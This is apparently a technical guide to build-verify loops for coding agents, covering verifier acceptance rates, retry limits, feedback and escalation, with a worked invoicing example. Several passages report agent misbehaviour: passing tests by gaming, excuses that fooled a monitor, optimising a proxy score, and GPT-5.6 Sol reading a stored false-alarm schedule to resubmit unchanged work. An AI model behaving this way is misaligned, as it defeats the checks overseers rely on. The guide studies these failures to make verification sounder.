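|---|---|---|---|
| BOBA-Bench | The request and the program; it could run its own tests | Work that an agent had submitted as finished, each paired with a correct version | 40 to 95% accepted |
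| Shen and colleagues | The bug report, the program and the patch; it could run its own tests | Patches that had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests | 45 to 78% accepted |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | A checklist based on the bug report and the program | Any failed patch by two smaller models | ROC-AUC 0.886 |
| Zhong and colleagues | The record of the builder's work | Tests passed by gaming | 86 to 89% caught on puzzles, 42 to 65% on larger tasks |

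Better information explains part of the difference. When Raghavendra and colleagues had the checklist written from the bug report alone, without access to the program, the success rate of the patches chosen with it fell slightly, by 4.0 points for one builder and 1.4 for the other.

The mix of wrong changes probably matters more. Many of the failed patches in the checklist study edited the wrong files or missed stated requirements, which a reader can spot. In the Django study, the tests had already removed patches like that. Suppose 80 of 100 wrong patches are crude and 20 are subtle, and a reviewer catches all the crude ones but only 4 of the subtle ones. The reviewer misses 16 of the 100, so its *f* is 16 percent. If the loop's tests reject the crude patches first, the reviewer misses 16 of the remaining 20, and its *f* is 80 percent. A verifier usually runs after the tests, so an *f* measured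 on unfiltered patches will be too low.

A monitor also has the narrower job of detecting cheating. It would have no reason to flag the fix that always rounds up, because that was an honest mistake. A special case for two lines of $1.03 is easy to see in a short program, and the record of the work may show the builder adding it after a test failed. A large program takes more reading, and the record includes the builder's excuses. One monitor accepted Claude Opus 4.1's "backward compatibility" excuse for the outdated Django setting.

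Checklists are still worth using, partly because they can catch problems that tests miss. When a patch passed the tests but scored poorly on the checklist, 54 percent of the checklist's objections were substantive, for example that the patch hid a symptom without fixing its cause. The other 46 percent were of little use, so a low score is a better reason to re-examine a patch than to reject it.

### Measuring your own verifier

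None of these rates will carry over exactly to another loop. A team can measure its own rates by running fixes it already knows to be right or wrong through a copy of the loop and counting the verdicts.

#### Choosing the fixes

The known-bad fixes should resemble what reaches the verifier, so each must pass the visible tests and fail a held-out one. The best source is changes that the team accepted and later had to undo. The team can create more by making single edits to correct code, as Sion and April did, and having a script confirm that each one meets both conditions. For the invoicing program, the known-bad fixes could include the one that always rounds up, the one that rounds each page of 12 lines, and one that taxes the price before discounts.

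Each known-bad fix should have a correct counterpart for the same request, as in BOBA-Bench. Otherwise a verifier could score well by rejecting whatever looks difficult. Some correct fixes should use an unusual approach, to reveal a verifier that accepts only the obvious approach.

Someone then has to check the labels. When Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 of theirs, they changed 11. Eight correct patches had been labeled wrong, mostly because a test checked for a detail that was not in the bug report, and three wrong patches had been labeled correct. Every label needs rechecking, not only those that differ from the verifier's verdict, because corrections to that group can only improve the verifier's score. A fix that rounds down the tax on a $1.05 invoice should not count as known-bad until the accountant has decided how to round half cents.

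#### How many are enough

A small sample gives only a rough estimate. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, found that a second model raised an important point about 8 of 20 completed answers. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from 19 to 64 percent.

The next table assumes that the verifier accepts exactly a fifth of the known-bad fixes. The last column shows how the uncertainty about *f* affects the share of accepted changes that are correct, with *p* = 0.75 and *s* = 0.95.

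| Known-bad fixes | Accepted | 95% interval for *f* | Share of accepted changes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 6 to 44% | 87 to 98% |
| 50 | 10 | 10 to 34% | 89 to 97% |
| 100 | 20 | 13 to 29% | 91 to 96% |
| 200 | 40 | 15 to 26% | 92 to 95% |

Testing a verifier on 20 known-bad fixes would show whether it accepts nearly everything, but could barely distinguish a good verifier from the reviewers that accepted 45 percent of the wrong Django patches. About 100 fixes is a sensible target, and going to 200 narrows the uncertainty range for its acceptance rate by only a couple of percentage points.

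The known-good fixes show how often the verifier rejects correct changes. If it accepts 59 of 59, the team can be 95 percent confident that it rejects fewer than 5 percent of correct changes. If it rejects one, the team needs 93 known-good fixes to reach the same conclusion. This rejection rate barely affects how likely an accepted change is to be correct. With *f* at 0.20, that likelihood rises only from 93.0 to 93.6 percent as *s* goes from 0.89 to 0.98. A team that can't test both kinds of fix thoroughly should therefore put most of its effort into the known-bad ones.

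The fixes used to test a verifier have to differ from one another. Reviewing the same patch again adds little, because a verifier that misses a fault once will probably miss it again. When Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 20 of the Django patches a second time at high effort, it changed none of its verdicts. Reviewing ten faults ten times each is therefore much less informative than reviewing a hundred faults once each.

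At the Django study's average of 9 cents per review for Opus at medium effort, 160 reviews would cost about $15. Most of the expense is in writing the fixes and checking the labels.

#### Comparing verifiers and combining them

To compare two verifiers, a team should run both on the same fixes and look at the known-bad ones on which they disagree. If the verifiers were equally good at catching faults, the same one would be right in all six of six disagreements about 3 percent of the time. If they disagree on a tenth of the known-bad fixes, the team would need about 60 such fixes to get six disagreements.

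The same run shows whether using both verifiers is worthwhile. Suppose each accepts 20 of 100 known-bad fixes. If their errors are independent, they should both accept about 4 of the fixes. If they both accept 15, the second verifier mostly makes the same mistakes as the first, and the team would gain more from a different kind of check, such as a property test.

#### Testing the machinery around the verifier

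A verifier's verdict also depends on the software that runs it. Xu and Chen deliberately broke their own system and found that it recorded a failed review as complete in three cases: when the reviewer had received only part of the material (as little as 1 percent), when someone cancelled the review at a late stage, and when the reviewer's program crashed after printing a well-formed verdict. They had already collected 25 results for another study when they found the last fault. Because the system hadn't recorded how each review ended, they couldn't tell which results the fault had affected, so they set all 25 aside and started again.

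A team should therefore test the loop with broken reviews as well as broken fixes. The team can cut off the diff halfway, stop the verifier before it finishes, and return an empty or garbled verdict. Each time, the loop should record that it has no verdict and not accept the change.

#### Estimating the builder's share

The formula still needs *p*, which planted fixes can't supply. The team can estimate it by having a person examine a random sample of the changes that reach the verifier, before seeing the verdicts. Or the person can examine a random sample of accepted changes, which directly measures how often they are correct. If all 59 changes in that sample are correct, the team can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of accepted changes are. This figure doesn't separate the builder's accuracy from the verifier's, so it may fall when the team switches to a weaker builder or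 gives the builder harder work.

The team needs to repeat the measurements whenever the verifier's model or instructions change. If it has used the planted fixes to improve those instructions, it needs new planted fixes for the next measurement, for the same reason that a builder should not see its held-out tests.

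## When to retry, stop or call a person

A false acceptance rate describes a single verdict, but a loop that lets the builder try again needs several verdicts on the same request.

### How retries add up

Suppose the builder can't solve a task, and the checks wrongly accept 10 percent of bad fixes. The chance that they reject ten bad fixes in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so there is a 65 percent chance that the loop accepts one. In general, if the checks accept a share *f* of bad fixes, the chance of accepting at least one in *n* attempts is

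1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Bad fixes accepted (*f*) | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 45% | 45% | 83% | 95% | 99.7% |

The last row matches Claude Opus 5.5's high-effort reviews of the Django patches. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. If the builder keeps making a mistake that the checks always catch, extra attempts only waste money. If feedback steers the builder towards whatever the checks accept, the risk may be higher than the table shows.

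Retries also produce correct fixes, so the risk has to be weighed against the benefit. Suppose the builder receives 1,000 requests. It has an 80 percent chance of success at each attempt on 800 of them, and no chance on the other 200. The checks accept every correct fix and 10 percent of wrong ones.

| Attempt | Correct changes accepted | Wrong changes accepted | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
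| 1 | 640 | 36 | 95% |
| 2 | 115 | 21 | 85% |
| 3 | 21 | 17 | 55% |
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 20% |
| 5 to 10 | 1 | 62 | 1% |

The builder soon finishes the requests it can do, so later attempts go mostly to those it can't. Stopping after two attempts leaves 188 requests for a person. Continuing to ten leaves only 70, but 93 of the 118 requests that no longer go to a person end in a wrong change.

If accepting a wrong change does *c* times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only when more than *c*/(1 + *c*) of the changes accepted on that attempt are correct. When *c* is 4, the threshold is 80 percent and the loop should stop after two attempts. When *c* is 1, the threshold is 50 percent and a third attempt is barely worthwhile.

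### Why more attempts cannot replace a better check

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies *resampling*, generating new solutions until one passes a check. For any one task, resampling makes it more likely that some solution passes, but it doesn't make a passing solution more likely to be correct. So if a stronger model's single attempt is correct more often than a weak model's accepted solutions are, the weak model can't match it even with unlimited attempts.

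The researchers tested this on two sets of short Python exercises, using the original tests to accept solutions and much larger test suites to judge whether they were correct. Accepted solutions from weaker models were wrong more often. The researchers then gave each correct solution one point and deducted points for each wrong one that passed the original tests. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. With a large enough penalty, the best policy was to make no attempts.

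The exact limits don't carry over to current loops. The models are old, the builders got no feedback between attempts, and most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. For some models, the error rate rose slowly enough that a much higher limit was worthwhile. But there is a ceiling whichever model is used, unless the check never accepts a wrong answer, as with a computer-checked proof of exactly the right statement.

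Later results are mixed. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* found that guiding a search with a verifier helped when there were few samples but did worse than plain repeated sampling as the number grew. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, got sustained gains by having a model generate more answers and verify them itself. Their method compares many candidates and picks the best, whereas a build-verify loop usually takes the first that passes. Both studies tested reasoning problems, not software repair. The closest evidence for repair is the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, in which most of the extra patches that passed after repeated revision were wrong.

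### What happens in longer loops

In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between visible and held-out pass rates after every step of a long search. The typical gap stayed above zero for every coding agent as the search went on, and the largest gaps often grew. With one search method, which always kept the version with the best visible score, the typical gap changed less over the search but still didn't close.

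An earlier study by the same team shows a clearer trend. Agents had up to 100 steps to speed up *GPU kernels*, small programs that run on graphics chips. They could see how fast each kernel ran alone (the proxy), but the real goal was to speed up training of a whole model that used it. The gap between proxy success and real success grew from 26.4 percent at step 10 to 57.8 percent at step 100.

Part of that gap may be harmless, since a faster kernel can be correct and still make no difference to the whole model. These agents also kept searching for a higher score, while a repair loop stops once a fix is accepted. The result is best read as a warning about loops that keep optimising a number after the required tests pass.

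The team then had the agent review itself. At certain points, the model reviewed its past edits and scores to judge whether it was exploiting the measure, and any warning was added to its later prompts. When each new best score triggered a review, the share of runs that improved only the proxy fell from 78.5 to 59.1 percent on the kernel tasks, but rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on a second benchmark, which consists of scheduling and packing problems.

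Reviewing at a random 15 percent of steps also helped with the kernels, but reviewing at 10 or 20 percent did not. There is no obvious reason for such a narrow optimum, so some of these differences may be noise.

Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026), in *Vestrum*, found something similar while improving the software around existing agents. Auditors that re-examined every finished answer broke nine correct answers and fixed five on one memory benchmark, and broke six and fixed two on another. These differences are small enough to be chance. The self-checks that their system kept all ran earlier. On programming tasks, for instance, the agent had to state what the code must preserve and prepare a way to test it before making its first edit. Self-review can help find questions worth testing, but it shouldn't replace an outside check or reopen work that has already passed.

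### What feedback buys

The 51 percent chain completion rate in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* comes from agents that were not told about their mistakes. In a second run, an agent whose work failed the hidden tests got the specification again, a notice that verification had failed, and one chance to repair the program before the next request. Average completion rose to 59 percent.

The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it could be due to chance. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a passing test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 points depending on the model. The agent made each repair in a fresh conversation, so it had to work out again how its earlier code worked before changing it. A loop that sends work back for repair therefore needs to rerun every regression test, not only the one that failed.

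More specific feedback worked better than repetition. The researchers compared the bare message with one that also named the failing tests:

| Model and setting | Repaired after one bare message | After repeated bare messages | After naming the tests once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, fresh conversation | 16.8% | 28.8% (four rounds) | 44.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, fresh conversation | 12.6% | 14.4% (four rounds) | 37.1% |
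| GPT-5.6 Sol, same conversation | 30.0% | 53.9% (eight rounds) | 46.4% |
| Kimi K3, same conversation | 29.5% | 58.7% (eight rounds) | 46.8% |

For the last two models, naming the tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of the bare message, and no round after the fourth added more than 3 points. Mistakes that the models never repaired took a median of more than 70 model calls each, compared with fewer than 20 for those they did repair. In the fresh conversations, about 12 percent of repairs made with the tests named broke another test, compared with 5 to 7 percent of other repairs.

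The researchers also rejected some correct work on purpose. When agents continued the same conversation, wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, while rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of feedback. Agents that still had the original conversation broke correct code in response to a false alarm in 1.4 to 1.7 percent of cases. In fresh conversations, they did so in 3.5 to 11.4 percent of cases when one correct submission in ten was rejected. This is a good reason to send the first repair back to the session that wrote the code.

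The researchers had to rerun the false-alarm experiment because they had stored the schedule of false alarms where the agents could read it. GPT-5.6 Sol opened those files in 13 to 19 percent of attempts. It resubmitted unchanged work after 11.3 percent of false alarms when the files were accessible, and after 1.4 percent when they were not. A loop's record of verdicts and remaining attempts needs the same protection as its held-out tests.

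### Setting a limit on attempts

An *attempt* here means a submission to the loop's final checks. The builder can run the visible tests any number of times without using up an attempt.

A team that has measured *f* can choose the highest acceptable chance of accepting a bad fix on a task the builder can't solve, then find the largest *n* that stays within it. If that chance is 25 percent, *n* is two attempts when *f* is 10 percent, five when it is 5 percent, and 28 when it is 1 percent. Few loops should use all 28, because the gains from repeated feedback fade well before then.

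Three attempts, meaning one build and two repairs, is a sensible default if *f* is below about 9 percent. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* uses "stop after 5 tries" in its example goal condition. The limit should apply to the whole request, so that starting a new builder doesn't reset it. A spending cap also helps, because attempts vary so much in price. Based on SpecBench's reported costs, an average run cost about $51 with Codex and $3 with Claude Code.

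Failures that the builder's work didn't cause shouldn't count as attempts. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write code-analysis tools, allows a run up to two extra tries after an infrastructure failure, such as a crashed machine. If the code already exists, only the verification runs again. Wrong code and refusals count as failures, and a later success doesn't replace an earlier failed run.

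Before repeating an action that affects the outside world, the loop should check whether the action already happened. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested an agent that had to use unreliable tools to activate a customer's account. When the agent simply retried after errors, it duplicated the action in 20 to 72 percent of cases, depending on how often the tools failed. For the invoicing program, the loop should check the test mailbox before sending an invoice again.

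Rerunning the verifier on an unchanged patch until it accepts is also a retry and raises the risk in the same way. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends making each verdict permanent. A rejected change returns as a corrected version with its own verdict. If a verifier crashes before reaching a verdict, the loop can run it again. If somebody thinks a verdict is wrong, a person should examine the evidence.

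### What to send back, and which version to keep

The builder should get every counterexample from a round at once, because reporting them one at a time uses up attempts.

The small pilot by Park and Choi offers some evidence that less feedback can be enough. Their agent averaged 110 sign-ups when it learned only whether each change was accepted, and 113 when it also saw the count. But the agent was looking for new ideas, not repairing a known fault, so the much larger BOBA-Bench experiment is the better guide for repairs.

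The loop also needs to save the last accepted version separately from the builder's working copy. When Park and Choi let their agent accept its own changes, later changes reduced sign-ups by 19 percent from the best version it had reached. A simple set of rules prevents this:

- A repair starts from the rejected patch, since most of that patch may be right.
- If a repair breaks something the previous patch got right, the loop discards the repair and returns to the previous patch.
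- When the attempts run out, the loop restores the last accepted version and keeps the rejected patches for whoever investigates.
- The next request starts from the accepted version. If it depends on the failed request, it waits.

BOBA-Bench did not test restoring an earlier version, so the case for the last two rules is indirect. Agents failed about twice as often when they built on an uncaught mistake, and restoring the accepted version removes the mistake. But restoring code doesn't recall an email or undo a database change, which is another reason to run attempts in a disposable copy.

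### Replacing tests that have leaked

Sending the builder a counterexample reveals the held-out test it came from, so that test needs a replacement. The replacement must fail on the rejected patch, or it doesn't check for the same mistake. The reserve tests, which the loop runs last, matter most for changes that needed several attempts, since those acceptances are the least reliable.

A repair may also copy the leaked example into the code. Parashar and colleagues faced a similar problem when improving agents from a handful of tasks, so they filtered out changes that stated facts about those tasks. On one benchmark, the filter rejected 5 of 19 proposals. A build-verify loop can roughly do the same by searching each repair for the amounts in the counterexample. A person should review any match, though a match doesn't prove that the repair treats the example as a special case.

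### When a person should decide

More attempts can't supply a missing password or settle an unclear rule. Chen and colleagues found that stuck agents had enough evidence to recognise the obstacle after an average of 7.5 steps, out of a budget of 80. The loop can therefore respond to the kind of failure without waiting for the limit:

| What happened | What the loop does |
|---|---|
| A temporary failure of the network or a machine | Tries again up to twice, without counting an attempt |
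| A counterexample shows that the program breaks a clear rule | Sends it to the builder if attempts remain |
| The reported bug doesn't occur | Closes the request and records the evidence |
| The builder lacks access to a file, library or service | Calls a person at once |
| The change is ready, but a required check can't run | Saves the patch as unverified and calls a person |
| The specification is silent or contradicts itself | Calls a person, without another attempt |
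| The same check rejects two different approaches | Has a person examine the check |
| The attempts, time or money run out | Restores the accepted version and calls a person |

Repeated rejection can mean that the check is wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a benchmark in which agents revive old software, reports 28 defects in its verifiers. Twenty-four rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the developers had first blamed the model.

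Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool for calling a person. Chen and colleagues added a monitor that checked for signs of an obstacle and prompted the agent to review the remaining work. Once the obstacle was removed, the agent succeeded at 21.8 percent of its tasks with the monitor, compared with 7.6 percent without it. The monitor used fixed rules, so adding one to a loop would not require paying for another model.

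### A complete run

The invoicing company allows three attempts. The times and prices below are invented, but the totals follow from the tax rule.

Before the loop attempts a fix, a person spends ten minutes approving the criteria. The loop runs the 200 old tests ten times, and they pass every time. The five new tests fail on the old code because totals are a cent off. The loop also stores 300 past invoices, including 200 one-line invoices that were all correct. A verifier then writes 30 tests from the specification, leaving the half-cent question to the accountant.

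**Attempt 1.** The builder taxes the whole subtotal but always rounds up. All 205 visible tests pass, because the old ones use round prices such as $10.00. The mistake shows up in the stored invoices, where 80 of the 200 one-line totals are now a cent too high. This is a blocking failure, so the loop stops before using the held-out tests or the verifier. It sends the builder this message: "One line of $1.01 totals $1.12, but the tax rule requires $1.11." That invoice becomes visible test 206.

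In **attempt 2**, the builder's code now rounds to the nearest cent, but separately for each page of 12 lines. It passes the 206 visible tests, the stored invoices, the two held-out invoices and the verifier's 30 tests. The verifier then reads the code and finds that the total for 13 lines of $1.02 is a cent short, so the loop rejects the change.

The 13-line invoice becomes visible test 207. Its held-out replacement has 14 lines of $1.03, which should total $15.86. The rejected patch gives $15.87, so the replacement catches the same mistake, as well as a repair that just adds a cent to long invoices.

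A person also spends ten minutes adding the month-end data that the verifier needs to check the monthly tax report. Adding the data doesn't count as an attempt.

On the third attempt, the builder changes the code to add up all the pages before calculating the tax. The 207 visible tests, the stored invoices, the three held-out invoices and the verifier's 30 tests all pass. The verifier reads the new code, tries longer invoices and checks the tax report, and finds no problems. The loop then runs a reserve test with 27 lines of $1.03, and the code returns the correct total of $30.59 including tax. Because the fix affects every invoice and took three attempts, a person spends ten minutes reading the diff and the verifier's report before approving the change.

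| Stage | Result | Machine time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and new tests | 200 pass, 5 fail as intended | 20 minutes | $0.80 |
| Verifier's tests from the specification | 30 tests, one open question | 8 minutes | $1.00 |
| Attempt 1 | Rejected: 80 stored totals newly wrong | 13 minutes | $1.20 |
| Attempt 2 | Rejected: 13-line invoice a cent short | 42 minutes | $1.50 |
| Attempt 3 | Accepted | 40 minutes | $1.10 |
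| **Total** | **Two rejections, one acceptance** | **123 minutes** | **$5.60** |

The person's 30 minutes cost another $30 at $60 an hour, more than five times what the models cost. Skipping the verifier's second phase would have saved a dollar or two but let the page-rounding fault through on attempt 2.

The loop merges the change and records a new baseline with all 207 visible tests. The three held-out invoices stay hidden, since the builder has learned only that they passed. The accountant has not yet answered the half-cent question. If the answer differs from what the program now does, it becomes the next request.
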